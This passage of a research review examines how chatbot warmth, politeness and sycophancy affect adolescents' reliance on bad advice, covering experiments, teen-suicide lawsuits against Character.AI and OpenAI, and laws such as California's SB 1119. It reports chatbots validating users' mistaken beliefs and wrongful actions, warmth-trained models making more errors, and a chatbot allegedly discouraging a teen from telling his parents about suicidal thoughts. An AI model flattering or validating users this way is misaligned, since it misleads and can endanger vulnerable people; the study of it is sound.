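Newer experiments have tested many ways of presenting wrong answers, but hardly any have varied humanlike cues. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list 18 studies relevant to how people handle AI errors. Only two varied something like a humanlike cue. One compared first-person expressions of doubt with impersonal ones, and the other varied politeness. Several tested explanations, which in one study made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

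The politeness experiment used signal detection, the method behind d′. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students aged 18 to 23 a hard multiple-choice quiz with 30 questions. Seventy-six students worked alone. Before answering each question, the others read a simulated chatbot's reply, written in a neutral tone for 68 students and a polite tone for 52. The reply was correct for 21 questions. For the other nine, it gave an invented answer that matched one of the wrong options. After each question, students learned whether they had got it right.

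| | No chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies accepted (of 21) | – | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| Invented replies accepted (of 9) | – | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quiz score | 39% | 68% | 69% |

The first two rows treat the published proportions as shares of all 30 questions. If they were shares of the correct replies and of the invented replies, students with the neutral chatbot would have had to find the right answer almost every time they rejected an invented reply. That is implausible, because unaided students mostly got these questions wrong.

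On this reading, students accepted most of the invented answers from both chatbots, but fewer from the polite one. Pak and colleagues report that students using the polite chatbot were slightly better at telling correct replies from invented ones, and more cautious about accepting any reply. They seem to have calculated both measures from the shares of all questions. The averages in the table give a d′ of roughly 0.4 for the neutral chatbot and 0.8 for the polite one, so the improvement may be larger than they reported.

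Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the difference between them. Students who used the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues suggest that these students paid closer attention to the chatbot's replies.

This result counts against a simple version of the first view, but the study tested politeness, which is different from warmth. The researchers had a chatbot add phrases such as "with respect", which sound more like a formal letter than a friend. The rewriting may also have changed the content. One invented answer credited Hearst Castle in California to a fictitious Italian architect, and the polite version added that the architect's contribution "warrants polite further inquiry", which could itself make readers doubt the claim.

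*The Decision to Verify* varied the chatbot's warmth and found the opposite. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Both results could be true, since stiff courtesy might make readers more careful while friendliness puts them at ease. The participants in Pak and colleagues' quiz were all adults, and none was asking about a personal problem.

A humanlike manner might also help a chatbot keep users' trust after it has made mistakes. Pak and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Parasuraman and Miller varied the reliability and manners of automation in a flight simulator. Trust and performance were about the same with polite but unreliable automation as with rude but reliable automation. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people are slower to lose trust in humanlike agents. If the same is true of chatbots, a teenager might keep accepting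 a friendly one's advice long after they would have stopped trusting a curt one.

However, later studies of politeness and trust in automation have had mixed results. Guyton and colleagues, whose work the quiz was meant to extend, found that people performed better with less polite automation when it recommended decisions, perhaps because they relied on it more. A humanlike manner is also not necessary for people to excuse bad advice, since the Shanghai pupils who kept using chatbots after bad answers mostly blamed their own prompts. A humanlike body may not be enough, because the youngest children in Singapore forgave a woman's mistakes more readily than a humanoid robot's.

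### Models trained to be warm

The evidence about the models themselves is stronger. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts of each reply the same. They further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model.

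The warm versions made more mistakes in all four areas tested. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the area. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average across models and areas was 7.4.

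The gap also depended on what else the user said. The researchers extended the questions with sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the model or stated a mistaken belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
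| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This pattern is worrying for young people who turn to chatbots when distressed, because a warm chatbot is supposed to help sad users with mistaken beliefs. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack respond that it is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and speculate about how it helps.

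Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. A company that ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects.

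It is less clear which kind of warmth causes the errors. The training replies combined empathy, informal language and words such as "we" with validation of what the user had said. Validation is close to agreement, so a model that learned to validate feelings may also have learned to validate beliefs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot must lose accuracy to acknowledge that a teenager is upset. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test whether this works.

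The models were also older than those most teenagers use now, and companies may use better methods to make their products friendly. Most of the questions had factual answers, but the researchers found early signs that warm models also side with users too readily when giving personal advice.

The two routes could combine in the invented example of 100 pieces of advice. If warmth training also raised humanlike version A's share of bad advice from 20% to 27.4%, the teenager would follow about 6 more good pieces and 8 more bad ones than with the plain chatbot, instead of 12 more good and 4 more bad. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit would fall from 3 to about two-thirds, and even advice about revision might exceed that ratio.

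### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a particular danger in personal advice, because users can seldom look up whether they were in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on questions about personal matters. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of cases.

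The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how much approval changed two average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproval.

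| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined three statements about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. These statements measured intentions, but participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds.

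In the first and third experiments, people rated their trust in the chatbot 6% to 9% higher when it told them they were right, and they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

A humanlike tone made no detectable difference to any of this harm. In their preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". People who read the friendly versions were no more convinced that they were in the right and no less willing to apologise. The tone also did not significantly change the effect of approval. However, judging by the published margins of error, the experiment could easily have missed a change of about 0.4 points in that effect, nearly a third of its size.

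Tone did affect how much integrity people thought the chatbot had. The preprint's figures imply that a friendly tone raised this kind of trust by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the reply disapproved, but lowered it by about 0.2 when the reply approved. Perhaps a friendly tone makes criticism seem better meant and praise less sincere. This gives some support to the view that chatbots should be both warm and honest. But the effect is only just statistically significant in the final paper, and it did not make people more willing to apologise.

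The experiment with labels fits the second view better than the first. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement about equally under either label. Approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, people rated approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective, and models rarely told users outright that they were right. Asked about someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, one model flattered the user in language unlike a friend's, calling the behaviour "unconventional" and suggesting that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

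Friendliness and readiness to pass judgement also vary separately between models. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, asked four models who was to blame in 690 simulated everyday conflicts, and none refused. GPT-4.1 Mini sounded warmest but usually offered thoughts without a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash sounded least warm but gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time. A teenager would therefore learn little from these models' tone about how readily they took sides.

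Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so all these results compare approval with disapproval. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, they instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Part of the difference may therefore arise because the disapproving chatbot made people more apologetic, perhaps including some who had nothing to apologise for.

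### Agreement that looks like deference

Sycophancy also makes deference harder to measure. Suppose a 15-year-old wants to stop taking an antidepressant because of its side effects. They ask a chatbot, which says this sounds reasonable, and they stop. A researcher who recorded only the advice and the outcome would count this as following bad advice, but the teenager might have stopped anyway.

A simple formula shows how large this problem could be. Let g be the share of cases in which the chatbot recommends what the user already wanted to do. Let k be how often users follow such advice, and d how often they follow advice that goes against their wishes. Then:

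share of advice followed = g × k + (1 − g) × d

Of these quantities, only d can reveal deference. Suppose that k is 95% and d is 40% for both a plain chatbot and a warm one, but the plain one agrees with users half the time and the warm one 80% of the time. Users will then follow 67.5% of the plain chatbot's advice and 84% of the warm one's. The warm chatbot's users are no more deferential, though the higher rate makes it seem more influential. The adjustment score has the same limitation, since it is undefined when the advice matches the first answer.

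The British adults in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported following advice more often when the chatbot flattered them. This could be because a chatbot that flatters people may also recommend what they already want. Comparisons between commercial chatbots are also hard to interpret, because those trained to be warm may agree with users more often and make more mistakes. If teenagers followed more bad advice from a companion app than from a plain assistant, the cause could be the app's manner, its tendency to agree with them or its errors.

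In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the participants who acted most deferentially may have been those who received criticism. Someone who first thought they had done nothing wrong, read that they had, and then apologised has moved towards the adviser's position, though perhaps because the argument was good. Participants who received approval may have kept the opinion they started with. The researchers asked for ratings only after the advice, so the results can't show how much either group's views changed.

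A chatbot that agrees with a teenager can still do harm, even if the teenager doesn't defer to it. People often ask for advice because they are unsure, and a sycophantic reply may settle a doubt that would otherwise have made them wait or ask someone else. Ibrahim and colleagues warn in their paper on overreliance that users may take a sycophantic answer as definitive or accurate, particularly when it matches what they already believe. The teenager with the antidepressant might have called a doctor if the chatbot had said nothing. To judge the harm, researchers would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot's approval.

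The habit of checking advice may also weaken. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that learners who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic regulated their own learning less and depended on the AI more. Those who felt the tutor challenged their ideas showed the opposite pattern. These are correlations, so it may be that dependent learners invite more agreement, for example by asking the tutor to confirm their answers.

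### An experiment to separate warmth, agreement and accuracy

An experiment with adolescents could separate these causes by varying them independently. Participants would answer a question with two options, say how sure they were, read a chatbot's reply and answer again. The researchers would write the replies in advance and randomly assign each participant to a warm or a plain version with identical recommendations and reasons. For each question, they would also decide at random whether the reply agreed with the participant's first answer. The advice would be good if it agreed with a right answer or disagreed with a wrong one.

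| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot agrees** | Good advice that confirms a right answer | Bad advice that confirms a mistake |
| **Chatbot disagrees** | Bad advice; switching is overreliance | Good advice; switching corrects a mistake |

The main test of deference is how often adolescents switch answers in the two cases of disagreement. If warmth made them switch more often in both, they would be following more advice of every kind, as with humanlike version A. If it did so only when their first answer had been right, warmth would be making bad advice harder to reject. If it mainly helped them correct their mistakes, that would favour the third view. If it made no difference, perceived competence would be the more likely explanation for any switching.

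To measure the effect of agreement, the study would need another group that answered each question twice without advice. This would show how often adolescents abandon a wrong answer on their own, and so whether a chatbot's approval stops them from doing so. A button for looking up the answer would record whether they checked before deciding. This matters because a warm chatbot might leave answers unchanged in a short test but discourage checking, which would do more harm later.

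The experiment would have to be large. Earlier rough estimates put the effect of a relational style on advice-taking at between 0.09 and 0.16 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 610 adolescents with each version of the chatbot if it were 0.16, and about 1,940 if it were 0.09. Detecting whether the effect differs between good and bad advice could take even more, unless each participant answered many questions.

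Researchers could not ethically give minors false advice about overdoses or self-harm. They could instead use harmless misconceptions about sleep, revision or everyday health, and correct every error before participants left. For personal advice, they could describe conflicts in which a large panel of adults and teenagers mostly agreed about who should apologise. Before and after the chat, participants would say what they would do. They would then write a message to the other person in the conflict, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Comparing approving and disapproving replies with a neutral one would show whether approval makes people stubborn or disapproval makes them apologetic.

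A second stage could add the model's own errors. Researchers would collect answers from an ordinary model and from a version trained to be warm, then present each set in both a plain and a warm voice. Comparing the two sets in the same voice would show how much harm the extra errors do, and comparing the two voices on the same set would show how much harm comes from the warm manner alone.

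## What laws and companies require of chatbots used by minors

Lawmakers and companies have acted without waiting for such experiments. Since 2025 they have introduced reminders that a chatbot is a machine, bans on chatbots claiming feelings to minors, and time limits or outright bans on minors' chats. Some of these measures remove humanlike cues, some aim to improve advice, and others restrict access. Two lawsuits by bereaved parents strongly influenced the debate.

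### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleges that developers deliberately give AI "anthropomorphic qualities to obfuscate between fiction and reality". Her son had talked to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, Garcia said that it was programmed to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that it told her son it loved him.

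Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts that the judge let the case continue and was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech". FIRE, a free-speech group, thinks the judge gave the question too little attention. Google said that it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and had not designed or managed the app. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the agreement in principle also covered several other lawsuits.

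Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. In a blog post on the day of the suit, OpenAI said its priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" and listed safeguards to improve (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In its answer to the suit that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said he had been at risk before he used it.

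The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case along with others. A single San Francisco court will now handle these suits, all of which concern OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The suits were still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

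Eight American states filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states cite sycophancy and the mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). But their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they could win on it without a court deciding how a humanlike manner affects users.

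Even a full trial of the parents' claims would probably not separate the possible causes of harm. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that companies hook children with humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, long conversations and detailed memory. A teenager who used such a chatbot experienced all of these together, and nobody can know how the same teenager would have fared with one that was equally agreeable but less humanlike. Prior distress is just as hard to rule out, because it can lead a teenager both to confide in a chatbot and to come to harm.

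Lawsuits also start from the worst outcomes. If 80% of distressed teenagers who use chatbots use a warm one, about 80% of the tragedies in that group would involve a warm chatbot even if warmth made no difference. Companies' internal evidence could be more informative than any one teenager's conversations, particularly if a company had randomly given users different versions of a chatbot and recorded what happened afterward.

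### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. The text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to give notice that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must always tell this to users they know are minors. During a continuing conversation, they must also remind these users at least every three hours and suggest a break. A minor whose conversations each last less than three hours might never see that reminder.

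The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that New York's law, S-3008C, came earlier and has similar provisions. The New York law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, for users of any age. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would require a notice every 30 minutes.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Anyone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to use an AI, so the duty may change little for its heaviest teenage users. Article 5 is more relevant to deference because it bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age and so materially distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant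 harm. A regulator would need evidence about behaviour to use this ban against a warm chatbot, and most research on adolescents lacks such evidence.

All these notices are meant to counteract a chatbot's humanlike cues, but its manner can stay the same. They may have little effect if people respond socially to machines out of habit, as Nass and Moon believed.

### Limits on claimed feelings and relationships

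California's second law goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that let under-18s use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from doing any of the following with a child:

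- claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human"
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"

These duties start on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and gives no separate date for this. California laws signed in the autumn normally take effect on the following 1 January, so as written, neither the old rules for minors nor most of the new ones will apply in the first half of 2027. SB 243's rules on notices and suicide prevention for users of all ages will remain.

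Under this list, a chatbot could still show some warmth, for example by acknowledging that being left out hurts, because that doesn't claim the chatbot has feelings. The relational chatbot that Kim and colleagues showed to American adolescents would have more difficulty complying, because its line "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime" arguably claims an emotion and encourages reliance. Their transparent chatbot would probably comply. If the earlier rough estimates are right, switching from the relational style to the transparent one would reduce advice-taking only slightly, and not necessarily more for bad advice than for good.

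The ban on flattery is partly meant to improve the quality of advice, but it covers praise more clearly than agreement. A chatbot can tell a teenager, in measured language, that they were right to cut off a friend without flattering them excessively. This may still be the kind of sycophantic advice that made adults less willing to apologise in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

SB 1119 also requires companies to turn off memory of earlier conversations by default, and only a parent can turn it on. For users aged 16 and 17, companies can offer memory if they have effective controls to keep it from weakening other protections. Memory helps a chatbot seem like a friend who knows the user, but it can also make advice fit the user better. Of the features the law covers, memory is the closest to one that has been tested for its effect on whether people follow advice. Adults in Luettgau and colleagues'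 study reported following advice slightly more often when the chatbot had personal information about them. The law exempts information needed for a child's safety, which might cover a serious allergy.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would bar companies from designing humanlike interactive services to make users dependent or replace social contact. Services would also have to prompt users to stop after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before a minor could use them for emotional companionship.

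All these rules have to define a humanlike chatbot, and the definition can leave out sources of bad advice. SB 1119 uses the definition in SB 243, which covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. If adolescents follow a chatbot's advice mainly because it seems competent, an impersonal tool that recommends the wrong dose of a drug could do as much harm as a companion chatbot that recommends the same dose, but the law might not cover it.

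### Crisis referral and advice about health

SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, drink, take narcotics or develop disordered eating, and from trying to diagnose or treat the child unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Companies must also stop it from discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult or professional about a health or safety concern, which is close to what the Raines allege ChatGPT did.

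If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the legal text requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this does not put the child in serious danger, or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline, or to do both. This is less strict than Lecher's description, which says that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

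Children with linked accounts must be told beforehand that a parent may receive an alert. This is fair to them, but some may confide less as a result, since most students in Charles and colleagues' study wanted guaranteed anonymity. An alert could save a teenager whose parents can help, but one who fears their parents may stop writing to the chatbot.

### Limits on age and time

Under SB 243, most protections for minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. SB 1119 requires companies to determine users' ages or apply the protections for children to everyone. It also limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's chatbots, unless a parent changes the setting. A teenager who reaches one company's limit can still use another company's chatbots.

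A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The federal GUARD Act, as introduced, would ban AI companions for minors. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions (Fortune, 2025). The inquiry gathers information from companies and does not set rules.

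Britain's Online Safety Act regulates content and access more than tone. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share, and those that search several websites. Services covered by the Act must protect children from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user and doesn't search the web could escape most of these duties, and the government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. Even then, a chatbot could tell a 13-year-old that it loved them without necessarily producing content that the Act restricts.

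Age and time limits reduce how much advice, good and bad, teenagers get from chatbots, but don't necessarily change how they treat the advice they still get. The other measures could change how they treat it, but the most closely related experiments don't show whether they do.

| Measure | Target | Closest experiment | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Cues | Norwegians aged 17 to 21 read advice with and without source labels | Ratings and recommendations |
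| No claims of feelings or a special relationship | Cues | Americans aged 11 to 15 read a relational and a transparent transcript | Ratings and preferences |
| No excessive flattery | Cues and advice quality | American adults received approval or disapproval | Ratings, intentions and written messages |
| No memory by default | Cues and advice quality | A chatbot did or did not have personal information about British adults | Whether they said they had followed its advice |
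| Crisis referral | Advice quality | Australian students tried a safety chatbot while playing a character | Whether the character clicked a support link |

SB 1119 will produce some new evidence. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, companies must assess its risks to children and describe how they evaluated them. Independent audits begin in 2029, though companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. But the only test with children that the law specifically requires is whether they and their parents can find and use the safety features, so a company could pass every audit without finding out whether children reject its chatbot's bad advice.

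### What the companies do

Several companies have restricted minors' access. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, which would end both their relationships with its characters and the advice they got from them. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters but keep its general assistant available to them. Anthropic's terms restrict Claude to adults. Google, by contrast, has opened Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts.

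An age limit works only if the company can tell how old its users are. The limit may also lead a determined 15-year-old to use a service with fewer safeguards, or a version meant for adults.

OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI, 2026). It automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Under the company's principles for this age group, ChatGPT must not engage in romantic talk, foster emotional dependence or "imply that it has feelings or consciousness".

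This wording is broader than California's, which covers claims of emotion. "I'm proud of you" certainly implies a feeling without quite claiming one. A written principle does not guarantee the behaviour. In Mock and colleagues' simulations, a similar instruction made failures on emotional dependence much rarer, but most replies still fell short of the full standard. OpenAI now publishes tests of how its models treat under-18s. The areas it names include self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, but not emotional dependence or implied feelings.

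Laws about humanlike cues barely address deference to a chatbot's competence, but the teen version of ChatGPT also has a feature relevant to it, called Study Mode. In this mode, ChatGPT asks guiding questions and takes pupils through a problem in steps. A homework reminder can direct pupils to it when they seem to want a shortcut, and pupils or parents can set hours when it is on by default. A pupil who has to explain each step is more likely to notice a mistake than one who copies the answer. OpenAI reports promising early gains in students' performance from tools of this kind, but better marks could come from good explanations alone. To find out whether Study Mode reduces overreliance, the company would have to plant errors in the steps and count how many the pupils caught.

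## Whether chatbots should be less humanlike when stakes are high

California's new law and OpenAI's rules for teenagers both aim to make chatbots safer by removing humanlike cues. Removing these cues can protect young people from bad advice only if the cues affect how they use advice, and it may also make them less likely to follow good advice. Researchers have tested labels, warnings, statements of doubt and supportive language, mostly on adults. A few have also asked whether style matters more or less when a mistake would be serious.

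### Labels, reminders and warnings

*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI labels on adolescents. At a high school in Henan, China, 60 pupils aged 15 to 18 looked at social media posts with replies from an AI bot, and at news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels. A second saw simple labels, such as "AI social bots" next to the bot's name. A third saw fuller labels, which either explained that a large language model powered the replies or urged care with the image.

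The simple label made pupils trust the bot more and feel more willing to interact with it, while the fuller label had no reliable effect on either. On the news posts, the simple label reduced trust, and the fuller one made pupils less willing to share them. Perhaps pupils want a news picture to be real but don't much mind whether a friendly reply comes from a person.

A notice that a chatbot is a machine could therefore raise trust in it, the opposite of what lawmakers intend. But the study is weak evidence about ChatGPT. Pupils who saw no label may have taken the bot for a person, a mistake that ChatGPT's users are unlikely to make. Only 54 questionnaires were usable, about 18 per group, and the researchers tested many outcomes. Pupils also rated replies to other people's posts and received no advice themselves.

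Repeatedly reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They point out that people attached to a chatbot already know it is a machine and often confide in it for that reason, which brings them closer to it. Some users are also sad that their companion isn't human, so a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. The researchers warn that in extreme cases it might encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot.

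Other research supports parts of this argument. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, quotes an isolated user who knows their chatbot is a machine and likes not having to worry about upsetting it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study, found that confiding in AI companions can increase dependence and overreliance. However, neither study compared users who received reminders with those who did not.

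The argument also has a gap, because another reminder gives users little new reason to confide in a chatbot if they already know it is a machine. The risk of distress is more plausible, because a reminder of a familiar fact can still hurt at a bad moment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to pause reminders and, according to Michigan State University (2026), on how best to word them. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) recommends frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most harm.

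Warnings about mistakes also seem to change little. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, messages about risk lowered people's trust in language models but not their confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on them. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. For example, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising. A teenager might therefore learn more from "this chatbot often gets doses for under-16s wrong" than from a general warning at the bottom of the screen.

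### Statements of doubt and links to sources

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and three saw answers from an AI search tool that was right on half of the questions. One of these three saw only confident answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with doubt, expressed in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

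People agreed with the AI tool 80.9% of the time when it was always confident, 74.8% when it sometimes expressed first-person doubt and 77.6% when the doubt was impersonal. Only first-person doubt reduced agreement significantly. It also raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 63.9% to 72.8%, close to the 74.2% they answered correctly without AI.

"I'm not sure" is humanlike language, yet it reduced deference in this experiment, which complicates the case for removing such language. It did not make the tool seem more human (3.00 on a five-point scale, against 3.07 for the confident version). A rule against all first-person language could therefore remove a useful warning. But the experiment doesn't establish that first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt, since agreement in those two groups did not differ significantly. Within each group, impersonal doubt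 reduced agreement more relative to confident answers (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than first-person doubt did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

People still relied on the tool too much. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw only confident answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI. In the first-person group, accuracy on these questions was 44% when the tool sounded confident and 52% when it expressed doubt. The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so a chatbot that expressed doubt when it was likely to be wrong might help more. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, and Ibrahim and colleagues described the same problem a year later. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends that designers have systems express doubt in the first person, but warns that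 such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

Links to sources let people check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and others gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each. An AI system answered half of them correctly, and its answers came with or without an explanation and links. Most people would have got the questions wrong alone, so wrong answers often seemed more plausible than right ones.

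| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Sources alone helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, people accepted almost as many wrong answers as when it had neither. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so adding sources may reduce overreliance less than the third row suggests.

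Most participants (61%) never opened a source. On questions the AI had answered wrongly, people were right 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% of the time when they did not. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly. They also do little to help a teenager who wants to know whether a friend is angry.

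### Supportive language at high and low stakes

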